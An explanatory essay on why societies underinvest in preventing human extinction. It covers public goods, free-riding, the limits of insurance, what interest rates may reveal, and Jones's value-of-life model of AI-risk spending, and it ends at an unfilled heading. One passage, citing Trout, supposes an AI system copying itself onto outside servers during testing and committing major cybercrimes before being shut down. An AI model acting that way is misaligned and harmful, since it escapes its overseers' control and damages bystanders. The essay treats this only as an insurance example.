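# Why societies underinvest in preventing human extinction: absent future generations, free-riding and the gap between private and social returns

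## The claim and the economic terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Since the early 2000s, a small number of philosophers and economists have argued that societies spend too little on reducing such risks, largely because of who pays and who benefits. Lowering the chance of extinction helps everyone alive and everyone who might live later, but a single government, firm or generation of taxpayers pays for it.

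Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, presented this as a puzzle in his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). People insure themselves against car accidents, sickness, burglary and death, but Leigh said that societies "still rely too heavily on luck" when it comes to risks to the whole species. Short-sightedness alone would be a poor explanation, since the same people buy home insurance. Leigh explains the difference by incentives. A home insurance policy pays the household that bought it, whereas a country that makes its laboratories safer protects other countries' citizens as well as its own.

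Most of the economics deals only with extinction, because it is the easiest catastrophe to model. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses a wider category that also includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. His estimate of a 1 in 6 chance over the coming century covers all three, but Leigh cites it as the odds of extinction.

### The terms

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, like the smoke from a neighbour's bonfire. A *public good* is something that no one can stop others from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish, like the light of a street lamp. A *global public good* is a public good that benefits people in every country, such as the eradication of smallpox. *Free-riding* means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it, such as listening to public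 radio without donating.

The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Suppose drivers will each pay $500 for a safety feature that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 drivers buy it, they spend $5 million in total and the feature prevents one death on average. The VSL is therefore $5 million, although nobody has put a price on any particular person's life.

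*Cost-benefit analysis* is the government practice of funding a measure when its benefits, in money, exceed its costs. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), the American judge and law professor Richard Posner applied it to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. If such a tsunami comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, the average toll is 2,500 deaths a year, and Posner compared that toll with the yearly cost of sirens and warnings.

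The *hazard rate* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened before. Even a low rate adds up over time. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) reports that before the 2005 New Orleans flood, the Army Corps of Engineers put the chance of such a flood there at 0.33 percent a year, which comes to almost 10 percent over thirty years.

The last term is the *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which a later benefit is marked down against a present one. Someone who values $105 in a year the same as $100 today discounts at 5 percent. Economists commonly use 3 to 5 percent, which is sensible for income but gives strange results for lives. Leigh points out that at 5 percent, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. At 3 percent, one life today is still worth about 2.6 million lives at that distance.

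Leigh puts discounting and survival into a standard formula for the welfare of a society over time:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing that people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and E means an average over the possible futures. The unusual term is S_t, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 forever after extinction. Extinction therefore makes every later term zero, whereas a depression lowers c_t only for some years.

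The value of eliminating extinction risk depends heavily on ρ. If the hazard rate is a constant h and wellbeing stays level at u, the formula reduces to W = u/(ρ + h), so the hazard has the same effect as raising the discount rate by h. If all of Ord's 1 in 6 risk per century were extinction risk, h would be about 0.18 percent a year. Permanently eliminating that hazard would raise W by about 6 percent if ρ is 3 percent, and would nearly triple it if ρ is 0.1 percent.

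### The wedge and the risk function

Let M stand for mitigation, meaning any spending or restraint that lowers the probability of catastrophe. Leigh states the core of the problem in one line:

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

One more unit of mitigation is worth more in total to everyone affected (its marginal social benefit) than to whoever pays for it (its marginal private benefit). The difference is the social-private wedge.

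Suppose a hundred households live behind a levee, and one more load of sandbags costs $50 and is worth $2 to each household. The load is worth $200 to the households together but only $2 to whoever buys it, so nobody buys it, even though every household would come out ahead if each paid 50 cents. More generally, self-interested payers add mitigation until the next unit costs more than it is worth to them individually. The best level for everyone is higher, at the point where the next unit costs more than it is worth to all of them together. Underinvestment is the difference between these two levels.

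A wedge between private and social returns does not always cause underinvestment. If the private benefit alone justifies every worthwhile measure, counting the benefit to strangers would not justify any more. This could be true of a large, rich country, whose citizens have a great deal to lose from extinction, and we can rule it out only by comparing the sizes of the benefits and costs.

Leigh then asks what mitigation acts on. Write p for the probability of extinction, A for the stock of technology that could cause catastrophe (capability) and D for the stock of safeguards against it (defence):

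p = p(A, D), with ∂p/∂A > 0 and ∂p/∂D < 0

More capability raises the risk and more defence lowers it. The effect of one more unit of mitigation is the sum of two terms:

dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

Mitigation holds capability back, so ∂A/∂M is negative, and it builds up defence, so ∂D/∂M is positive. Both products are then negative and the risk falls. (The Treasury's published text has ∂D/∂M as negative, which must be a slip, since mitigation would then weaken the safeguards.)

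In biology, screening orders for synthetic DNA restrains A, while wastewater monitoring that catches an outbreak early raises D. In AI, closer scrutiny of systems that help to design their own successors restrains A, while alignment research, or research on making AI systems pursue what people actually want, raises D. Leigh notes that better biological modelling helps people design both vaccines and pathogens, so a single research grant can raise both A and D, and its effect on p depends on which increase is stronger.

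### Five forces

Leigh names five forces that hold mitigation down:

1. People not yet born would bear much of the loss from extinction, yet they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or compensate anyone for protecting them.
2. Survival is a global public good, so when one country lowers the risk every country gains, and each government has a reason to hope that others will pay.
3. Innovation carries an externality: firms and states earn profits or strategic advantage from capability, while the benefits of defence spill over to rivals and to later generations.
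4. Nobody has a long run of data on species-ending events, so policymakers may be working with an estimate below the true risk.
5. Prevention is poor politics, because a government that averts a disaster has nothing to show for it, whereas everyone can watch a government respond to a crisis.

The point about the unborn counts only for those who give weight to future lives, and philosophers disagree about whether to do so. On the *total view*, the loss of good future lives matters in itself. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists, so a couple who decide against having a child have wronged no one. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it kills, but people who never come to exist would lose nothing.

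Leigh treats all five as causes of the wedge, which is a little loose, because uncertainty does not by itself drive private and social benefits apart and can push estimates up as well as down. In *The Big One*, a 2007 review of Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the legal scholar Edward Parson noted that people tend to ignore very small probabilities but overestimate them when the danger is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded. Engineered plagues and rogue machines are arguably all three. The politics of prevention does involve a gap between what a measure is worth to society and what it is worth to the politician who funds it, but that gap would exist even in a world with a single country and no future generations.

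### Where the idea comes from

The central idea predates Posner's book. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) wrote that reducing such risks is a global public good, so the market may undersupply it. All future generations also have a stake in it, which multiplies the harm by a further factor that depends on how heavily one discounts the future. Bostrom doubted that treaties would come easily, because strategic bargaining could make it impossible to pay every reluctant country to join, even if all would be better off with everyone in. He also wanted dangerous technologies slowed and protective ones sped up, a policy he called differential technological development. This policy expresses in words what Leigh's A and D represent. Bostrom made these points briefly in a long catalogue of existential risks and calculated nothing from them.

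In a 2004 book covering asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism, Posner argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle all of these risks even when their probabilities are little better than informed guesses. Future generations play a small part in his calculations. To price extinction, he counted 6 billion deaths and then only doubled the number to account for future lives lost. According to the contents list at the bookseller Powell's, his chapter on why so little is done sorts the causes into cultural, psychological and economic factors, so incentives were only part of his explanation. Parson found the call for more effort persuasive but the general method thin and unevenly applied.

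The public-good argument had reached policy advice by 2017, when the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre at Oxford, warned that individual nations will tend to underinvest in reducing disaster risk because the benefit is global. In his 2020 book, Ord wrote that humanity lacks the "coordination and foresight" to avoid irreversible mistakes. Leigh credits Ord with joining the two problems. Protecting the species requires countries to act together and to act for future generations, and these are hard for different reasons.

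Some arguments for more spending do not depend on the welfare of future generations. The chapter *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* rejects concern for future generations as a basis for policy because many voters do not share it and because it would justify extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk. The chapter argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports doing much more, even if future generations do not matter at all. If that is right, the absence of future generations from politics cannot fully explain underinvestment, because governments are failing to fund protection whose benefits to people alive today would exceed its cost.

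### What would count against the claim

The claim would be wrong if spending already matched the benefits. Posner's rough test for this, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, divides society's yearly spending on avoiding a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would make sense. If the real probability is much higher, society is spending too little.

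Parson recounts a calculation in which spending on asteroids, about $4 million a year, looks about right for one size of strike and far too small for another. Posner put the cost of a 10-kilometre strike that ends humanity at $600 trillion. At that cost, the spending equals the expected yearly loss if the yearly probability is of the order of 1 in 100 million, which is close to the scientific estimates. On Posner's figures, a 2-kilometre strike that kills 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion, more than the extinction of everyone. The spending would match that expected loss only if the yearly probability were about 1 in 800 million, but the real probability was about 1 in 250,000.

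The losses are ranked oddly because Posner valued a life at $50,000 when the yearly risk is below one in a million, and at $2 million otherwise. Parson saw no good reason for the lower figure. Without it, the reassuring result for the larger asteroid disappears too.

Parson also found a deeper fault in the test, which is that it compares totals, when the right budget depends on what one more dollar achieves. Suppose spending E lowers the probability P of a loss L according to P = kE^(−α), so that 1 percent more spending cuts the probability by about α percent. The sum of spending and expected loss, E + PL, is then lowest where E/L = αP. Posner's rule leaves out the α. If α is 0.1, the right budget is a tenth of what the rule suggests, and if no available measure has any effect, the right budget is zero. Low spending is therefore weak evidence of underinvestment. Growiec and Prettner say in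 *The Economics of p(doom)* that spending to reduce extinction risk from AI is close to zero, but that is a failure only if more spending would reduce the risk.

The shortfall could also be real but have a cause unrelated to who captures the benefit. Bostrom suggested that people may not take existential risks seriously because they have never witnessed such a disaster, and that some avoid the topic because it is depressing.

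Smaller disasters give some support to this rival explanation. The people threatened by the New Orleans flood were alive, lived in one city and could vote, and the odds of a flood were on record. Leigh says that many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity when COVID arrived, although a national stockpile mostly protects the nation that pays for it. Unborn generations and foreign free-riders can explain little of the neglect in either case. If the wedge is the main cause of underinvestment, neglect should get worse as the payer's share of the benefit shrinks. If prevention is just as neglected when the beneficiaries are living neighbours, then psychology and domestic politics explain more of the problem, and treaties or a voice for future generations would fix less of it.

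## Why insurance works for house fires and not for extinction

Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture puts the yearly chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300. If an insurer covers 10,000 houses and every fire costs $300,000, it should expect about 33 fires and $10 million in claims a year. The fair premium is therefore $1,000 per house, before the insurer adds its staff costs and profit.

Without insurance, a household loses nothing in most years and $300,000 in a year when it has a fire. The standard deviation of its yearly loss (the usual measure of how far outcomes stray from the average) is about $17,300. If fires are independent, averaging over n houses divides that figure by √n, so with 10,000 houses the standard deviation of the average claim per house is only about $173. An insurer holding $1,500 per house could pay for fifty fires, and more than fifty would occur in about one year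 in 400.

All of this depends on the fires being independent. If the losses of any two houses have a correlation of c, the standard deviation of the average claim becomes:

$17,300 × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)c)

The 1/n term shrinks as the insurer insures more houses, but the term with c does not. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from $173 to about $1,740, and adding houses cannot bring it below $1,730. If c is 1, either every house burns or none does. The insurer then collects $10 million a year until it owes $3 billion, which is 300 years of premiums.

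Insurers manage the risk of a city-wide fire or a regional earthquake by spreading it more widely, including by buying their own insurance from companies elsewhere. This works only if the disaster spares those companies, and extinction would spare none.

### What insurance needs

Fire insurance requires losses that are mostly independent and odds that insurers can estimate well enough to set a price. The insurer must still be able to pay after the loss, and somebody must be alive to claim the payout. The price should also reward precaution, because insured people may otherwise grow careless, which economists call moral hazard.

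Losses from extinction cannot be independent, because everybody loses at once. In *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, Spence and Zeckhauser describe an insurance contract as an agreement that the people who turn out lucky will pay those who turn out unlucky. Extinction leaves no lucky people, no insurer and no claimant. Life insurance can pay a spouse or children after the insured person dies, but extinction kills the heirs too.

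Insurers can look up the odds of a house fire in a table, but not the odds of extinction. An insurer that is unsure of the odds can still charge more or limit its payout, so if poor data were the only problem, somebody could sell cover against extinction, though it would be expensive and perhaps badly priced.

A price could reward precaution even without insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests that governments could charge premiums for disasters too large for commercial insurers, with higher premiums for riskier activities. For an existential risk, Trout says, the premium would be a tax on the danger that a company imposes on others, and the state could spend the money on safety. The weak point is setting the rate, because an official who undercharges for extinction risk may never find out, whereas a private insurer that undercharges loses its own money.

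### Paying for a loss and lowering its odds

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes three things that everyday talk of "insurance" lumps together, and economists still use its categories. Market insurance pays the victim after a loss. Self-insurance is spending that makes the loss smaller if it happens, such as buying a fire door. Self-protection is spending that makes the loss less likely, such as replacing old wiring.

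The blog Healthcare Economist sums up the self-protection model by writing the probability of a loss as p(e), which falls as effort e rises. If e is in dollars, the loss is L and the owner cares only about the average outcome, the owner should keep spending until

−p′(e) × L = 1

At that point the last dollar of effort cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken this incentive. Suppose new wiring costs $200 a year and halves the chance of fire, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 600. The wiring would prevent an average of $500 a year in fire losses, so an uninsured owner should buy it. A fully insured owner whose premium stays the same saves nothing by rewiring. But if the insurer inspects the wiring and halves the premium, the owner saves $500 a year, or $300 after paying for the wiring. With a well-priced policy, the owner therefore pays less after reducing the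 risk, even if the house would never have burned down. Nobody gets a lower bill when the risk of extinction falls, which is part of why preventing it has little political appeal.

Market insurance can't cover extinction because no one would be left to receive a payment. Self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, is also impossible because extinction can't be partial. A stocked refuge that keeps a few thousand people alive through a nuclear war reduces the damage from the war, but with respect to extinction it is self-protection, because it reduces the probability that humanity dies out. All other mitigation is also self-protection in this sense.

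Leigh's comparison with household insurance is therefore partly an analogy. Americans pay property and casualty insurers about $0.9 trillion a year, far more than any society spends on mitigation, but those premiums are mostly evidence that people want money when something goes wrong, and much weaker evidence of what they will pay to prevent it. A cautious household might even buy full cover and leave its old wiring alone, since insurance pays out after a fire, while rewiring leaves the household slightly poorer if the fire happens anyway.

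Fire brigades and vaccines are closer comparisons than insurance. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply Ehrlich and Becker's categories to whole countries, which can also choose between reducing a disaster's damage and making it less likely. Cook and Graham extend the theory to irreplaceable things, those with no perfect market substitute, and consider the value of protecting them collectively. Money cannot replace a child the way it can replace a kitchen, so for losses of that kind most of the value has to come from prevention.

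Leigh's point about who benefits still holds if we compare preventing extinction with preventing house fires, rather than with insuring against them. A household that rewires its own home keeps most of the gain, just as it does when it buys a policy.

### Can any market price serve as a warning?

Homeowners also learn about their risk from premiums. An owner who is quoted $5,000 for cover that costs the neighbours $1,000 learns that something is wrong with the house. No insurer quotes a premium for extinction, and other financial prices are a poor guide to the risk.

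The economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, set out why. In standard theory, an asset that pays Y at some future date has a price today of

V = E[M × Y]

where E is an average over possible futures and M is how much an extra dollar is worth to investors in each of them. After extinction M is zero, because nobody is left to want the dollar. Now take two assets that pay out in the same year, such as a government bond and a claim on a mining company's profits. A higher chance of extinction lowers both prices in the same proportion, so their ratio stays where it was. Comparing such assets can therefore never reveal the chance of extinction. What might move is the price of future money in terms of present money, which is the interest rate.

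In a January 2023 essay, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to ask whether investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They started from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is the discount rate, including the chance of death, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how much people dislike year-to-year changes in their spending. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save, and those who expect to be very rich have little reason to, so either expectation makes lenders scarce and raises rates. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, a jump in growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would take the real rate from 3 to 31 percent. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction next year should be willing to borrow $10 at any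 rate below 100 percent, because at 100 percent they would owe $20, with an even chance that nobody will be around to collect it.

Chow and colleagues then applied their model to forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at about 45 percent. They assumed that it would cause extinction in 15 percent of cases and 30 percent growth in the rest. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent with no prospect of such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades or were making an enormous mistake.

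That is weak evidence about extinction risk, whatever it implies about AI timelines. In the essay's model, increasing the chance that the AI would be deadly from 0 to 100 percent moved the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. A bond trader who saw rates jump could not tell whether investors feared extinction or expected to get rich. Slower dangers would barely affect rates. Ord's risk estimate of 1 in 6 per century would add at most about 0.18 percentage points to the real rate. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) records yields briefly falling by half that much before a single bond auction in August.

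A trader who foresees extinction may also be unable to profit from it. Suppose a trader knows for certain that humanity will end in 2035. The obvious bet is to short long-term bonds, which pays if interest rates rise. But the bet makes money only if other people come to share the trader's belief and push rates up well before 2035. If they never do, the trader loses money for years and dies without collecting. Bets on ordinary events do not have this weakness, because the people who predicted the event can collect after it happens.

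Chow and colleagues accept that the bet fails if extinction comes overnight, but point out that borrowing still works because the borrower gets the money now. Such borrowing seems unlikely to move a market. Few lenders offer large unsecured loans that fall due in fifteen years, and one rich pessimist's extra spending is tiny compared with the world's savings. Interest rates would probably rise only if millions of ordinary savers changed their habits.

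People seem to respond to their own risk of death. The essay cites evidence that Malawians saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But nobody can confirm a forecast of extinction the way a doctor can confirm a diagnosis.

Theory does not settle whether interest rates should rise or fall. The academic version of the essay, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), finds that a higher risk of death raises real rates in every class of model it considers. According to the paper, though, greater uncertainty about growth can lower them, because people save more as a precaution. A disaster that leaves survivors can lower rates for the same reason, so the effect of fearing a terrible war could cancel out the effect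 of fearing extinction. The economist Caleb Maresca has published models with opposite results. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and rates rise. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2 to 11 percent and the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero.

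The data are also hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading laboratories released major AI models, from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Under the simplest model, this implies that the average release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either doom or limitless plenty, by about 0.1 percentage points, which would be a strange conclusion to draw from faster AI progress.

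Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, give a more optimistic explanation, that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. But Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found a similar pattern in corporate bonds, which safer public finances would not obviously explain. He also added open models, whose weights anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one, and the two roughly cancelled out. The technology is much the same in both cases, so these movements probably don't reflect the risk of extinction.

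Real rates have climbed a long way since the 2023 essay. On 20 August 2026, the American government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest since it resumed issuing them in 2010. There are too many other explanations to tell whether this is the rise the essay described. Tipswatch attributes it mostly to an inflation shock. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies, so AI enters that explanation only through borrowing.

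### Disasters that leave someone to pay

A catastrophe short of extinction leaves victims who can sue, and usually a company to sue, but the company cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when its assets would not cover the harm it might do.

Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets and a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest of the debt. If a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of the accident, it prevents $100 million of expected damage a year but saves the company only $5 million, so the company does not buy it.

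Compulsory insurance can fix this. If the company must buy $20 billion of cover, a fair premium is $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it, so the safeguard pays for itself. The company might shut down instead, but if it cannot afford the premium, its business may not be worth the danger. The cover has to be compulsory because no company would choose to insure against debts it will never pay.

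Trout cites studies in environmental law which find that companies with limited assets take less care, and that requiring them to insure can help. Limited assets also have a small effect in the other direction, because a company close to bankruptcy spends money on safety that would otherwise go to its creditors. This effect matters little when the accident is very unlikely.

Sometimes the law limits liability. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry owes after an accident. Reactor operators must carry private insurance, and above that amount they all share the bill for an accident at any one plant, which gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. Damage above the cap costs the operators nothing more and falls on the victims or the taxpayer.

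Governments also step in when losses are too correlated for private insurers. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share their losses from large attacks. This kind of backstop keeps insurance available, but people who expect a rescue may have less reason to take precautions, which Trout calls *charity hazard*. A state can survive losses that would bankrupt an insurer, but it could not survive extinction.

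### Insurance for AI developers

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurance makes the world safer overall only when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the carelessness that comes with having cover. Insurers can inspect their customers, set conditions, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research.

Trout argues that they have the best chance with rare accidents that cost more than $100 million and hurt people who are not the company's customers. Unlike customers, these bystanders have no power to abandon an unsafe product. One of Trout's examples is an AI system that copies itself onto outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

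Insurers might also fund some of the safety research that companies neglect. A developer that does this research pays the whole cost up front, while its rivals share the results. Car makers and drivers had a similar problem, and car insurers helped to solve it by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. A few large insurers can agree to share the cost far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers can.

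The conditions are demanding. Trout does not expect the right kind of market to form by itself and wants governments to require insurance specifically for catastrophes. A broad requirement that mostly covered small, everyday harms would do much less good. A single specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, ideally as a mutual, which its customers own. Developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. They would be liable even without proof of fault, leaving their lawyers less room to argue against paying.

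Legal scholars who doubt that insurance reduces risk cite cases in which insurers cut prices to win customers, accepted superficial compliance or helped companies hide information. Trout's argument for insuring AI risks is qualitative and does not estimate how much harm insurance would prevent. It also covers only accidents. Attackers cannot buy cover for harm they cause on purpose, so insurance would do little to restrain a terrorist with an engineered virus.

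The amount that insurers can cover is also limited. Trout estimates that any one company can insure at most about $20 billion commercially. In 2025 the largest technology companies had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid that themselves, so compulsory insurance would mainly make smaller developers more careful. COVID cost the world trillions of dollars, while all the spare capital behind American property and casualty insurance comes to about $1.1 trillion. No AI developer could pay the full damages for a disaster on the scale of COVID.

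As of late 2025, very little of this cover existed. Insurance brokers generally expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the small harms that AI had caused so far, such as false information and copyright violations. Very few policies explicitly covered AI risks, although that was starting to change. Insurers were also writing more exclusions, and Verisk, a company that supplies standard policy wording, was preparing new ones for generative AI. Almost all policies already excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

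Insurance could still lower the risk of extinction indirectly. Trout calls existential risks "obviously" uninsurable by commercial companies, but argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should help prevent larger ones where the two are correlated. This is plausible for AI systems and laboratories, where better containment guards against both, but less plausible for measures that only limit damage. For example, an insurer would pay for faster repairs after a cyberattack because they reduce its claims, but they wouldn't help against an AI system that nobody could stop.

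## What survival is worth to people alive today, and what is spent on it

Avoiding extinction has no market price, so economists take the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is estimated from smaller risks, and apply it to a risk that everybody shares. The method leaves out later generations unless economists add them, so they can use it to test whether people alive today spend too little by their own standards.

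### Where the price comes from

American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly from wages. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more. The VSL is then $1,000 divided by 1 in 10,000, or $10 million. Economists also look at what shoppers pay for smoke alarms, airbags and bicycle helmets. European agencies more often ask people directly what they would pay for a small cut in risk.

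Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley report the values of a statistical life used by US agencies in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. The Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The environmental and health agencies both used figures slightly above $12 million.

Officials use these numbers in cost-benefit analysis. If a government will pay $10 million per expected life saved for safer roads but refuses to pay $1 million per expected life saved to prevent a pandemic, it could save more people by moving money from roads to pandemic prevention.

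### What a selfish society would pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the value of a statistical life (VSL) to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. Spending that much makes sense only if it reduces the risk, so Jones built a model that includes how effective the spending is.

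A typical person has an income of y, spends x on mitigation and consumes the rest, c = y − x. A single danger arrives at the end of a period lasting perhaps ten years, and it kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors go on to enjoy V, the wellbeing of the rest of their lives, which β discounts because it comes later. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

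u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

One more dollar of mitigation costs u′(c), the wellbeing that the dollar would have bought today. In return it raises the chance of survival by −δ′(x). The person should keep paying until the two sides are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

This is the rule for rewiring a house again, except that the possible loss is the rest of someone's life.

To put numbers into it, Jones uses an elasticity, η = −δ′(x) × x/δ(x), which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Multiplying both sides of the condition by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives:

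x/c = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c) × c)

If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, the left side equals s/(1 − s). The right side multiplies the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Average American consumption was about $56,000 in 2023, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. Jones guesses that η is at least 0.01 and takes 1 percent as a reasonable risk over two decades:

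s/(1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

This suggests spending about 1.8 percent of GDP, or roughly $550 billion a year in the United States. The formula is equivalent to Parson's correction of Posner's test, which sets the budget at the elasticity times the probability times the loss. Halving the elasticity roughly halves the answer, and nobody has measured the elasticity. In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8 percent from 0.1 × 0.1% × 180, using ten times the elasticity and a tenth of the risk. The results match because these two changes cancel out, so the second estimate does not confirm the first.

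### The full model

The short calculation treats η as fixed. In the full model, Jones assumes that mitigation can remove only a share φ of the risk and that each extra dollar removes less than the one before:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no mitigation, and α measures how quickly spending lowers it. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 percent, the danger arrives after ten years, and mitigation can remove at most half of the risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, which, as Jones put it in August 2025, would lower the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

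That sounds like poor value, yet the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without mitigation is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk without mitigation is 2% | 23.2% |
| Mitigation can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
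| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| VSL is $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years, not 10 | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |

If each dollar spent on prevention reduces more risk, the best budget falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because there is less risk left to reduce after the first few years.

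The baseline answer is almost nine times the 1.8 percent from the short calculation. The whole increase comes from the elasticity, η, which is an assumption about how well spending reduces the risk. At the best level of spending in the baseline, η is 0.275, more than 27 times the 0.01 that Jones used as a cautious guess. The other two factors are smaller than in the short calculation.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

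Jones is more restrained in the summary of the published chapter, where he says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios. The August slides describe spending a third of 1 percent, or about $100 billion a year, as straightforward to justify.

### When the best spending is zero

In 33.1 percent of the runs, the best policy was to spend nothing. This happens when even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs, which Jones expresses approximately as:

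ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. Willingness to pay (WTP) is how much people would give, measured in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. If the danger arrives in 10 years, a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left by then, so Jones reduces the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, this lower value equals about 120 years of consumption. If the risk is 1 percent and half of it is removable, WTP is 120 × 1% × 0.5 = 0.6 years of GDP.

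The baseline therefore gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is comfortably above 1 but not enormously. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of money were a fifth as large, the result would be 0.6 and the best spending would be zero. Under the other baseline figures, someone who thinks AI has a 0.2 percent chance of killing everyone should therefore want to spend nothing, while someone who puts the chance at 1 percent should want to spend nearly a sixth of national income. Informed people's estimates of that chance differ by much more than a factor of five.

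In the short calculation, optimal spending can never be zero, because a fixed elasticity makes the first dollars extraordinarily effective. In the full model the first dollar has a limited effect, which seems more realistic.

Each simulation run finds the best budget for someone who already knows the true risk and the true effect of spending, but a real government must choose before it knows either. The simulations therefore don't imply a one-in-three chance that governments should do nothing. On Jones's distributions, the first dollar of mitigation buys several dollars' worth of safety on average, so a government with those beliefs should spend something even though the money may turn out to be wasted. The 8.1 percent average is not the budget that such a government should choose, because it is an average of budgets chosen with full knowledge of the risk and the effect of spending.

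### Selfish, but all paying together

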